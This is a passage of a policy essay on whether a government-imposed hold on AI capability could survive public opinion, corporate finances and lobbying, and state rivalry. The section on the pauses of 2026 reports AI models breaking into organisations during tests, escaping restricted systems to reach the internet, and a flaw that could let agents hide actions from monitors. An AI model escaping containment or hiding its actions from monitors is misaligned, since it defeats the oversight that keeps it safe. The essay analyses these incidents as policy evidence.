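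Public opinion protects a hold only if politicians expect to lose votes by ignoring it. The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first real test, and pollsters got very different answers. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

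The gap probably arises because Buchanan appears to have ranked issues against each other, whereas voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres mattered to over half of voters but were not the most important issue. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin cited in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, people strongly opposed data centres but worried more about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

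Many people therefore care somewhat about AI, but very few rank it as their top concern. Such support can help a hold pass after a frightening event. It is less useful six years later, when a government could relax the hold without attracting much attention and offer voters something they rank higher, such as cheaper goods. No party is closely identified with the issue either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. That might help a hold survive a change of government, but no party would have built its reputation on defending it.

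### Data centres as a rehearsal

Opposition to AI has gone furthest where people can see it being built. On 3 November 2026, voters sided with limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. They passed 27 restrictive measures, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures favourable to data centres (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). In the Ohio towns of Sunbury and Perry, restrictions won 79% and 87% of the vote (WVXU, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026).

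People mostly gave local reasons for opposing data centres. Ohio voters talked to WVXU about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. CBS News found that views on data centres go together with views on AI, and a campaigner quoted by Nazzaro and Frazin thinks the buildings represent a fear of being replaced. But a town that objects to its power bill can be won over with money. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many of the measures apply only above a certain size or for a limited time, and advises developers that projects which pay for their own power infrastructure may be well placed. A voter satisfied by such an offer isn't defending a capability hold.

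Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said in 2026 that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres, a year after promising to make it the centre of AI development. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials had to shut down an automatic permit system. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who said the pause existed in name only and promised a proper moratorium, won the election. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to a research firm's estimate in The Free Press Journal.

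One election in a bad year for Republicans is limited evidence. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more sceptical of data centres and won. The Texas case is still encouraging because an outside group noticed that the pause was not fully holding, and an opponent had a reason to tell voters. Data centres are easy to spot because they are large and their permits are public. Campaigners would have much less evidence of a secret training run, so a capability hold would need inspectors to detect violations.

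The ballot measures also suggest a way to make limits last. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), voters in one Kansas community approved a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, which only another public vote can reverse. A national hold could have the same kind of rule. It would protect the hold from a government that wanted to drop it quietly, but the public could still vote to end it.

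Local opposition is a particular problem for a near-human hold. Plan A's economy needs an enormous number of new data centres and robots during the slowdown, and people would have to live near them. An early cap needs less new construction, although running existing models for many more customers would still take some. Slowing construction in America may also just move it elsewhere. Analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal expect some projects to go to other states, and projects could also go abroad.

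### Whom would people thank?

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a policy, once adopted, can create its own defenders. Paul Pierson argued in "When Effect Becomes Cause" (1993) that policies change politics by giving people money or services they then want to protect, and by teaching them what government does for them. The standard example is Social Security, the American state pension, which gave retired people an income and a shared interest in keeping it. Retired people became some of the country's most reliable voters. Policy feedback depends on people noticing a benefit and tracing it to the policy that provides it.

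People often don't recognise the benefits they get from government. Suzanne Mettler, in *The Submerged State* (2011), discusses a 2008 survey in which 57% of respondents said they had never used a government social programme. When interviewers went through 21 programmes by name, 94% of those people said they had used at least one. Many of the programmes were tax breaks or subsidised loans, which people see as keeping their own money or dealing with a bank. Mettler argues that such programmes build little public support for themselves, while the industries that profit from them are well aware of their value.

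A capability hold looks worse than a tax break by this standard, because the tax break causes the benefit. AI would provide cheap legal advice or a new drug with or without the hold, and perhaps sooner without it. The hold lowers the chance of disaster, but nobody can point to a disaster that didn't happen. A patient cured by an AI-designed drug in 2036 might thank her doctor or the company that made the model, but it would be odd for her to thank a treaty that stopped the company from making a better one.

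However, AI companies don't get much gratitude either. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, according to Gallup (2026). In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity under Plan A, with "lots of equivalent products" competing for customers. People rarely feel loyal to the supplier of a commodity like electricity. The more likely danger is that they will take the benefits of AI for granted and blame the government for whatever still goes wrong.

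Taking services for granted can also help a hold. When Buchanan told focus groups that data centres support services such as GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that those services already worked fine, so they saw no need for more data centres. They showed little gratitude for what data centres provide, a pattern Mettler would recognise, but people who are content with what they have feel no urge to push capability further. They might not be as content with existing cancer treatments.

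Pierson's later work on welfare cuts points to another advantage of a hold. Governments find it hard to take benefits away because the losers notice at once. A hold only denies people things they have never had, so they can easily overlook what they are missing, at least until someone convincingly describes a cure they could have had. But ending a hold takes nothing away either, unless people expect it to end in disaster. Voters would fight to keep their dividend, but would defend the hold only if they thought the dividend depended on it.

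### How many jobs would a hold cost?

Job losses could undo public support for a hold, because people who lose their jobs to AI during it may not care that the rest of the country is richer. In the Gallup and Bentley survey, nearly 80% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected an increase. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% expected fewer jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

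Evidence of job losses is patchy so far. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reviews the main studies. One by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update, "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", put these workers' employment 19% below that of their peers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it wasn't closely linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may be driving part of it. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations had barely changed.

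Forecasts for a world with much better AI vary far more. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public to predict the American economy, including what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Such AI would be at least as capable as the AI in a near-human hold. Even then, the experts expected growth of only around 4% a year. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or ten million jobs, to AI.

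An economy growing at 4% a year takes almost 18 years to double, whereas the one in AI 2040 doubles nearly every year and leaves only 8% of Americans in paid work. Both scenarios assume AI of broadly similar ability. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they expect very capable AI to affect it differently, and much less because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. The number of jobs lost could therefore vary widely even if AI capability were held at a fixed level.

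The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes much the same view. In two of its five scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In one of these, people stay involved in most work and new roles appear, while in the other, many workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go overseas. A third scenario is a problem for supporters of an early cap. Progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, but there is still considerable job loss and only a modest economic gain.

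AI 2040's figures are probably too high, but the economists' forecast may be too low: in it, AI that outperforms people at most tasks raises growth by only about two percentage points. If AI were held near human level, its effect would probably fall between the two, which could still be the largest change in work that any living voter has seen.

### Stop, reverse or redistribute?

A capability hold doesn't stop job losses, because firms can keep replacing people with existing systems. So a worker's attitude to the hold should depend on whether AI has already taken her job or would take it only if AI improved.

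Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), imagines driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Capping AI before it can do his job reliably would protect his wages. Millions of workers like him would defend such a cap, whether or not they had thought about superintelligence. Once AI can do his job, a hold no longer helps him. In AI 2040, at most 8% of Americans still have a job that further AI progress could take when the hold begins, so few people have this reason to defend it.

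People who have already lost their jobs might instead try to reverse AI's use through bans on automation or rules against layoffs. At the panel Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said that rules on AI layoffs would be hard to enforce because it is hard to tell when automation caused a job loss. Reversing AI's use would also raise prices for everyone else. Reversal seems most likely under an early cap, when displaced workers can still imagine getting their old jobs back and the gains from AI are too small to compensate them generously.

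Redistribution becomes more attractive as the gains grow. Karger and colleagues found that the public supports both a job guarantee and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Among economists, 72% support retraining, 37% a basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Retraining makes very little sense in an economy where 8% of people have work, because it relies on most people being able to find other jobs.

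The public may also have less power to insist on its share by then. A contributor to *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, a LessWrong discussion, wants a worldwide popular movement now, while most people still have some power. Workers can strike, and governments need the taxes they pay. At near-human capability, machines could supply most of the output and tax revenue. People who have the vote would keep it, but governments could more easily ignore voters who can no longer disrupt the economy by striking.

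### Would a dividend tie people to the hold?

Plan A proposes paying people so that they will support the hold. By the previous argument, though, the payments protect the hold only if people think that ending the hold would end the payments, and that depends on where the money comes from.

If the dividend is a share of total output, people would expect more capable AI to increase it. Public ownership has the same weakness, because citizens who own part of the AI companies would gain, like other shareholders, when those companies built something more valuable. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 1999, about 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. Residents clearly defended the dividend, but it gave them no reason to want less drilling.

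A dividend from scarce permits, by contrast, could give recipients a reason to keep the limit. Plan A would fund its dividend from the proceeds of its computing permits, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Suppose a government sells 100 permits at 10 each, and so has 1,000 to hand out. If it raised the limit to 400 permits and the price fell to 2, it would have only 800. Recipients would lose a fifth of their dividend unless the government taxed the extra output to make up the difference.

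But those permits ration computing power, so a government could keep them while letting AI become more capable. Better AI would probably make each permit more valuable and the dividend larger. To tie the payment to the capability hold, the law would have to end or cut the dividend if the country broke the hold. Voters might see that as a threat. Plan A's provision for destroying new data centres if the deal fails would have a similar effect without such a law, provided people knew about it and believed it.

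People also have to believe in the dividend before it can win them over. Kokotajlo describes a future in which people's material needs are more than met, but Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, doubted on the same panel as Mamo that proposed basic incomes would be enough. Voters who don't trust their government with AI would find it hard to believe its promise of extraordinary wealth within ten years. The hold also needs support abroad. According to the LessWrong discussion, Plan A gives people outside the United States a smaller dividend because that seemed more plausible. They would live with the same risk and disruption for less money.

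### Could persuasive AI change people's minds?

AI can also influence public opinion, which the discussion so far has treated as something people form for themselves. In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. In earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, reported in "The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence" (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training for persuasion made more difference than model size, and that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

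That second result is a problem for an early cap, because a hold on general capability might not stop developers from making an existing model more persuasive. At near-human capability, the tools would presumably be even more persuasive, and far more people would get their news, advice and company from them.

An AI's ability to persuade people in an experiment doesn't mean it could control an election, because participants agree to talk to the AI and real voters hear from the other side the next day. In the AP-NORC poll, only 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to help decide whom to vote for. Supporters of a hold could use the same tools as its opponents, so the effects might partly cancel out.

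They would cancel out less if one side ran the assistants that everyone used. A company that wanted a higher limit wouldn't need advertisements, because its assistant could tell anyone who asked about an illness that a more capable model might have found a cure. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would guard against this kind of manipulation because companies would have to reveal how they train their models, and customers could switch to an equivalent product. That protection would be weaker if people couldn't check a model's values, or if every company selling one would profit from the same change in the law.

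## Would AI companies and their investors accept a hold?

Most voters care a little about AI but more about other issues. A limit on capability could decide whether a company that sells only AI survives, and such a company can pay people to work on the issue every day.

### Why a few firms can out-organise the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes often defeat large groups with small ones. Suppose a hold would cost four companies $250 billion each, and would spare each of 330 million Americans a danger they would pay $10,000 to avoid. The public's total stake is $3.3 trillion, more than three times the companies'. But a company that could cut the odds of the hold by one percentage point would gain $2.5 billion on average, so it could justify spending heavily on lobbying. A citizen whose letter raised the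 odds by one in a million would gain a cent on average. She probably won't write, since she would also benefit from a hold that others won.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who loses and who benefits. Most of the direct losses from a capability hold would fall on a few companies, while the benefits would be spread over everyone. Wilson called the politics of such policies "entrepreneurial", because they usually need a campaigner or politician to rouse the public, often after a scandal, and overcome the organised losers. The danger is that the companies will keep fighting the policy after the public loses interest. Policies that benefit a few firms while everyone else loses a little, which Wilson called "client" politics, tend to last because the firms defend them and hardly anyone else notices. A hold would therefore be more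 likely to last if it gave some companies a reason to want it.

The industry already spends money on elections, on both sides of the debate over regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. These sums are tiny compared with what the companies have at stake, so a serious attempt to impose a hold would probably lead to far more spending.

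### What the companies stand to lose

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 showed how much was at stake. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, according to *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (Financial Express, 2026). The opening share price on 19 November made it worth about $2 trillion, including shares promised to staff.

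OpenAI's finances are less public. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that its annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion ("OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B", September 2026). The biggest spenders are the technology companies that build data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025 (Tom's Hardware, "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026", 2026).

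Investors are paying mostly for future revenue. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation made sense only if its revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow at least fivefold by 2030 to justify that valuation, which is only half the company's price in November.

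Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on growth. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, at about $895 billion, or roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a much lower total of at least $417 billion, but says the figure could nearly double if it included contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned.

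Under a hold, Anthropic could still use the chips to run existing models for more customers. But its income depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that Anthropic admits this mismatch in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. If growth slowed, Anthropic could struggle to pay its bills. It does have time to adjust, with $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and over $100 billion more from the listing and a private share sale.

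Many of the companies that would lose from a hold also own parts of each other. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chipmaker TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in that private sale. Google and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, rent it computing power and sell its models to their own customers. A hold that hurt Anthropic would hurt them as shareholders, suppliers and resellers, so Olson's small group could organise easily.

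Ordinary savers have a stake too. AI stocks accounted for nearly three quarters of the 2026 gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Voters who want AI to slow down may be less keen once they see how a slowdown affects their pensions, and companies opposed to a hold would certainly point out the effect.

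### Would an early cap meet less resistance?

AI companies and their investors would fight even an early cap, because it would threaten the profit they expect as well as what AI earns now. Share prices already reflect much of that expected profit. This weakens the argument that a cap would be easier for the industry to accept now, while AI earns less than it will later.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of shareholders' losses under an early cap. PitchBook put the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models, at about 44% in the second quarter. At the third-quarter rate of revenue, that margin would produce about $30 billion a year in gross profit. Suppose the cap stopped the business growing and, unrealistically, the company spent nothing on research, sales or administration. If investors paid 20 times yearly profit, a fairly generous price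 for a company with no growth, Anthropic would be worth $600 billion. Its shareholders would have lost 70%, or $1.4 trillion.

The loss would be smaller if customers kept finding new uses for existing models. Profit of $100 billion a year would support the November price at the same multiple, and revenue has grown much faster than reaching that profit would require. But a lot of the growth came from selling better models. According to Yeni Şafak, over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers might stay if new models stopped arriving, since they would still want the best one available, but nobody has seen what an AI company earns when its newest model is two years old.

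Now suppose a near-human hold begins in the mid-2030s, when the same company earns $200 billion a year. At 20 times profit, it is worth $4 trillion if investors expect no further growth. If they expect superintelligence to double its profits, they might pay $8 trillion, and the hold would cost them $4 trillion. They would lose a smaller share of their money than under the early cap, but nearly three times as many dollars. Lobbying seems to depend on the number of dollars at stake, so the early cap would probably meet less resistance, though its $1.4 trillion loss at one company would still meet plenty.

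Shareholders react strongly to much smaller disappointments than a hold. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week after it disclosed some of its results. Its revenue growth had slowed from 145% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third.

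Advance notice could reduce the loss from a hold. Plan A would give investors about five years' notice, so people who bought shares after the deal was signed would pay a price that reflected the ceiling. A government that imposed an early cap within weeks of a frightening accident would give investors no such warning. However, people who had bought shares cheaply because of a ceiling would make large profits if the government raised it, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for that.

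### Could companies profit from a plateau?

A hold would also save companies the cost of the next, larger training run. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If its gross margin was still about 44%, it must have spent around $8 billion on everything other than running its models. Halving that spending would have turned the loss into an operating profit of about $3.5 billion.

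No company can safely make this saving alone. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned investors its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. A rule that bound every company would remove that danger. Congress's ban on cigarette advertising on American television and radio, which took effect in 1971, is a similar case. The tobacco companies had offered to give up the advertising themselves if they all stopped together and the government exempted their agreement from competition law.

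Some investors might welcome an end to the spending race. Saini and Wang describe a worldwide sell-off of shares in the autumn of 2026, as investors began to doubt that trillions of dollars of data centres and chips would pay for themselves quickly enough. Because these investors were worried about low returns, they would prefer a hold to a race that ruins everybody, but would still choose a race they expected their own company to win.

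Whether a plateau stays profitable depends mainly on competition. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best private ones by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. The Chinese company Moonshot sells one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If the leading companies had to stop making their models more capable, rivals might catch up within months, and customers would have little reason to pay extra.

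Prices were falling quickly even without a hold. OpenAI cut some of its prices by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Companies can still make money because people seem to use cheap models for easy jobs and pay a lot more for the best model when the job is hard. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of what customers spent there. A hold would shrink the premium for the best model as other models caught up.

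Total spending on AI could keep growing even if prices collapsed. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, thinks a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending as long as usage kept rising at its current pace. But much of the benefit would go to customers, and Plan A's rules on published research and computing permits would make that happen faster. The public might then have good reason to defend a near-human hold, while the companies running the AI might have little reason to.

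Governments could make the companies more willing to accept a hold by licensing only a few of them to run near-human AI and banning similarly capable open-weight models. The licensed companies could then charge high prices for years without worrying that a newcomer would release a better model. The hold would become an example of what Wilson calls client politics, and the companies would probably defend it well. But the public would pay more for AI, and power over it would be concentrated in a few companies, as Carlsmith fears. Those companies would also be rich enough to campaign for a higher ceiling whenever they thought they could reach it first.

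### Can investors force a company to carry on?

Shareholders can't easily remove Anthropic's leaders for accepting a hold. Its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses most of its directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. Investors can fairly object to that, but it mostly helps supporters of a hold.

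Investors can still put pressure on the company without voting. They can sell its shares, which lowers the price and makes it harder to raise money or pay staff with new ones, and lenders can refuse to refinance its debts. The founders' control also protects a decision to speed up, not just a decision to hold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI safety, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Founders who believe this would not need pressure from shareholders to speed up.

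OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, citing AI safety and calling even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Yeni Şafak says OpenAI is waiting to see how the market receives Anthropic, and both reasons could be true. Saini and Wang expect OpenAI to list by early 2027, so the delay will probably not keep public shareholders out for long.

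### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic once had a policy that came close to a private capability hold. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguards that the company promised to have in place before building more dangerous models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability outran the safeguards. Some employees seem to have taken this seriously. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses listening to the sirens.

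Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026). The company was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge, and investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026.

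The dates fit the theory that companies abandon restraint as it becomes more expensive, but they don't prove it, because competition changed over the same period. Even a company with no shareholders might reasonably refuse to stop alone if it thought a less careful rival would take the lead. A careful player in a stag hunt would also adopt the new condition. Either way, a promise that a company can rewrite gives very little protection during a hold, when the company would be more tempted to rewrite it.

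### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, while competition was fierce. OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and covered some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results). OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) describes this pause. Anthropic announced its own pause in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

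| Company | What stopped | How long | What prompted it | What stayed on sale | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | The Hugging Face break-in | Released models | OpenAI's own decision, after it tightened controls |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests | Released Claude models | Anthropic's own decision |
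| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Released models | Repairs and further security tests |
| OpenAI, October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | GPT-6 Astra | Left to OpenAI |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, though OpenAI said it found no easy way for them to do this without being detected by its monitors.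 OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed about three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, had reported weaknesses found in a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

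Anthropic had set a higher standard a few months earlier, in a June post quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. The post said that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." In each of the pauses in the table, the company that paused judged for itself when it was safe to continue. The pauses resembled temporary stops to fix a fault, and none set a level of capability that models must not exceed.

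The companies also gave up much less in these pauses than they would in a hold. A five-year hold would last more than 160 times as long as OpenAI's 11-day pause. The companies kept selling their existing models and launching new ones. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it announced its own pause.

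OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. Reuters reported it on 28 September in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 six days earlier, so OpenAI gave up the release when it had most reason to answer a rival. But a company can still use what it learned from a cancelled model to build the next one. By late October, Zvi was already waiting for a version 6.2.

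The pauses remove one objection to a hold, because they show that AI companies can stop their most advanced training at short notice and that an interruption of a week or two doesn't ruin them. Under a government order, the companies would also have to stay stopped after they had repaired the fault, even while they believed the next model would make them richer.

### Do the companies want a rule that binds everyone?

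The companies might accept more restraint if their rivals had to accept it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, that slowing down for even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries.

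Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". More than 1,100 employees also called for pacing. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. An agreement without Meta would leave the others facing a well-funded rival, and Chinese companies would still have to join.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Neither made the same promise about slowing down, and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The launch is consistent with what Amodei asked for, even though it looks hypocritical. In a stag hunt, where cooperating benefits a player only if the others cooperate too, a player can reasonably want everyone to wait but refuse to wait alone.

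A company also risks little by promising to stop if everyone else does, as long as nobody expects that to happen. It could favour a general slowdown in public and then object to every particular law as too weak, too strict or too easy for China to evade. A company would give stronger evidence that it would accept a hold if it supported a bill with a definite ceiling, accepted inspectors who could shut down its training runs, and kept supporting the bill when the ceiling turned out to be just below the capability of its own next model. None of the statements made that autumn went nearly that far.

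Anthropic's statements about acting alone are hard to reconcile. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Zvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't pace the frontier on its own, beyond letting the evaluators in. The prospectus is probably the better guide to Anthropic's plans, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

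Anthropic has a selfish reason to want its rivals restrained. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors a serious accident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business. This gives every company an interest in the others' safety, even if its managers don't think about extinction. But companies could satisfy this interest in preventing accidents with inspections and security standards while capability kept rising.

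Employees could matter more than you would expect from their numbers, because they are well placed to report a secret training run and companies can't train new models without them. Many are also paid partly in shares, which a hold would make less valuable. Anthropic's staff could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, while most existing shareholders must keep much of their stock for up to 180 days. After May 2027, employees who want a hold will find it easier to sell their shares before saying so.

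## Would governments keep a hold as the prize for breaking it grows?

Governments can order companies to stay in a capability hold, but nobody can order the United States or China to do so. The hold will last only if both countries continue to think it is worth keeping and each believes the other does too.

### What does a state gain from AI?

At today's level of AI, much of a state's gain comes from building computing clusters. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect America's biggest technology companies to spend the equivalent of about 2% of the country's GDP on these clusters this year. An early cap might make them cancel a lot of this spending. Cancelling half would remove spending equal to 1% of GDP, although part of that would have gone to foreign chipmakers. Politicians would see the loss within months but would see no gain in safety to offset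 it.

Governments also compete to host data centres. The same Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. The United States and the United Arab Emirates lead the paper's ranking of countries, largely because big projects move fastest there. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A government that wanted a hold without hurting this business would limit what people train in data centres and leave the number of data centres alone, as Plan A does.

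More capable AI would greatly increase tax revenue. If it raised growth from 2% a year to the 4% that economists expected in the survey by Karger and colleagues, the American economy would be about 21% larger after ten years than with 2% growth. If the federal government kept collecting about 17% of output in tax, it would have nearly $1.5 trillion more to spend each year, roughly what Social Security costs now. In AI 2040, where output nearly doubles every year, the extra revenue would soon exceed today's entire budget.

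Most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's incomes and wages, so a government whose citizens had lost their jobs to AI would have to tax the machines or their owners. Plan A does this by selling computing permits. A state that got most of its revenue from permits would depend on its data centres about as much as some Gulf states depend on oil.

A capability hold also leaves armies and intelligence agencies free to use existing systems, unless the treaty says otherwise. Today's models can already break into computer networks, and a state with near-human AI could run millions of expert-level AI analysts, hackers and weapons designers. Its economy would itself become a military threat. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander supposes that America's economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be about nine times what it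 was at the start, even if neither side broke a limit on AI. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor.

### Why is a rival's breakout more frightening near human level?

A state in a hold worries most about a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its rival could overpower everyone else. Under an early cap, a rival that cheats still has to build expert-level AI before it can build superintelligence. If that takes two years and inspectors need a month to notice, the other side has 23 months to respond. Under a cap near human level, the rival already has AIs that can do the research. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, mainly because of the computing power that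 builds up under Plan A. Inspectors who need a month would then notice too late.

Under those conditions, a government might leave a hold it would rather keep because it fears that its rival is about to leave. Any stag hunt has this weakness. A country that moves second usually has time to recover, but it might not when AI is near human level.

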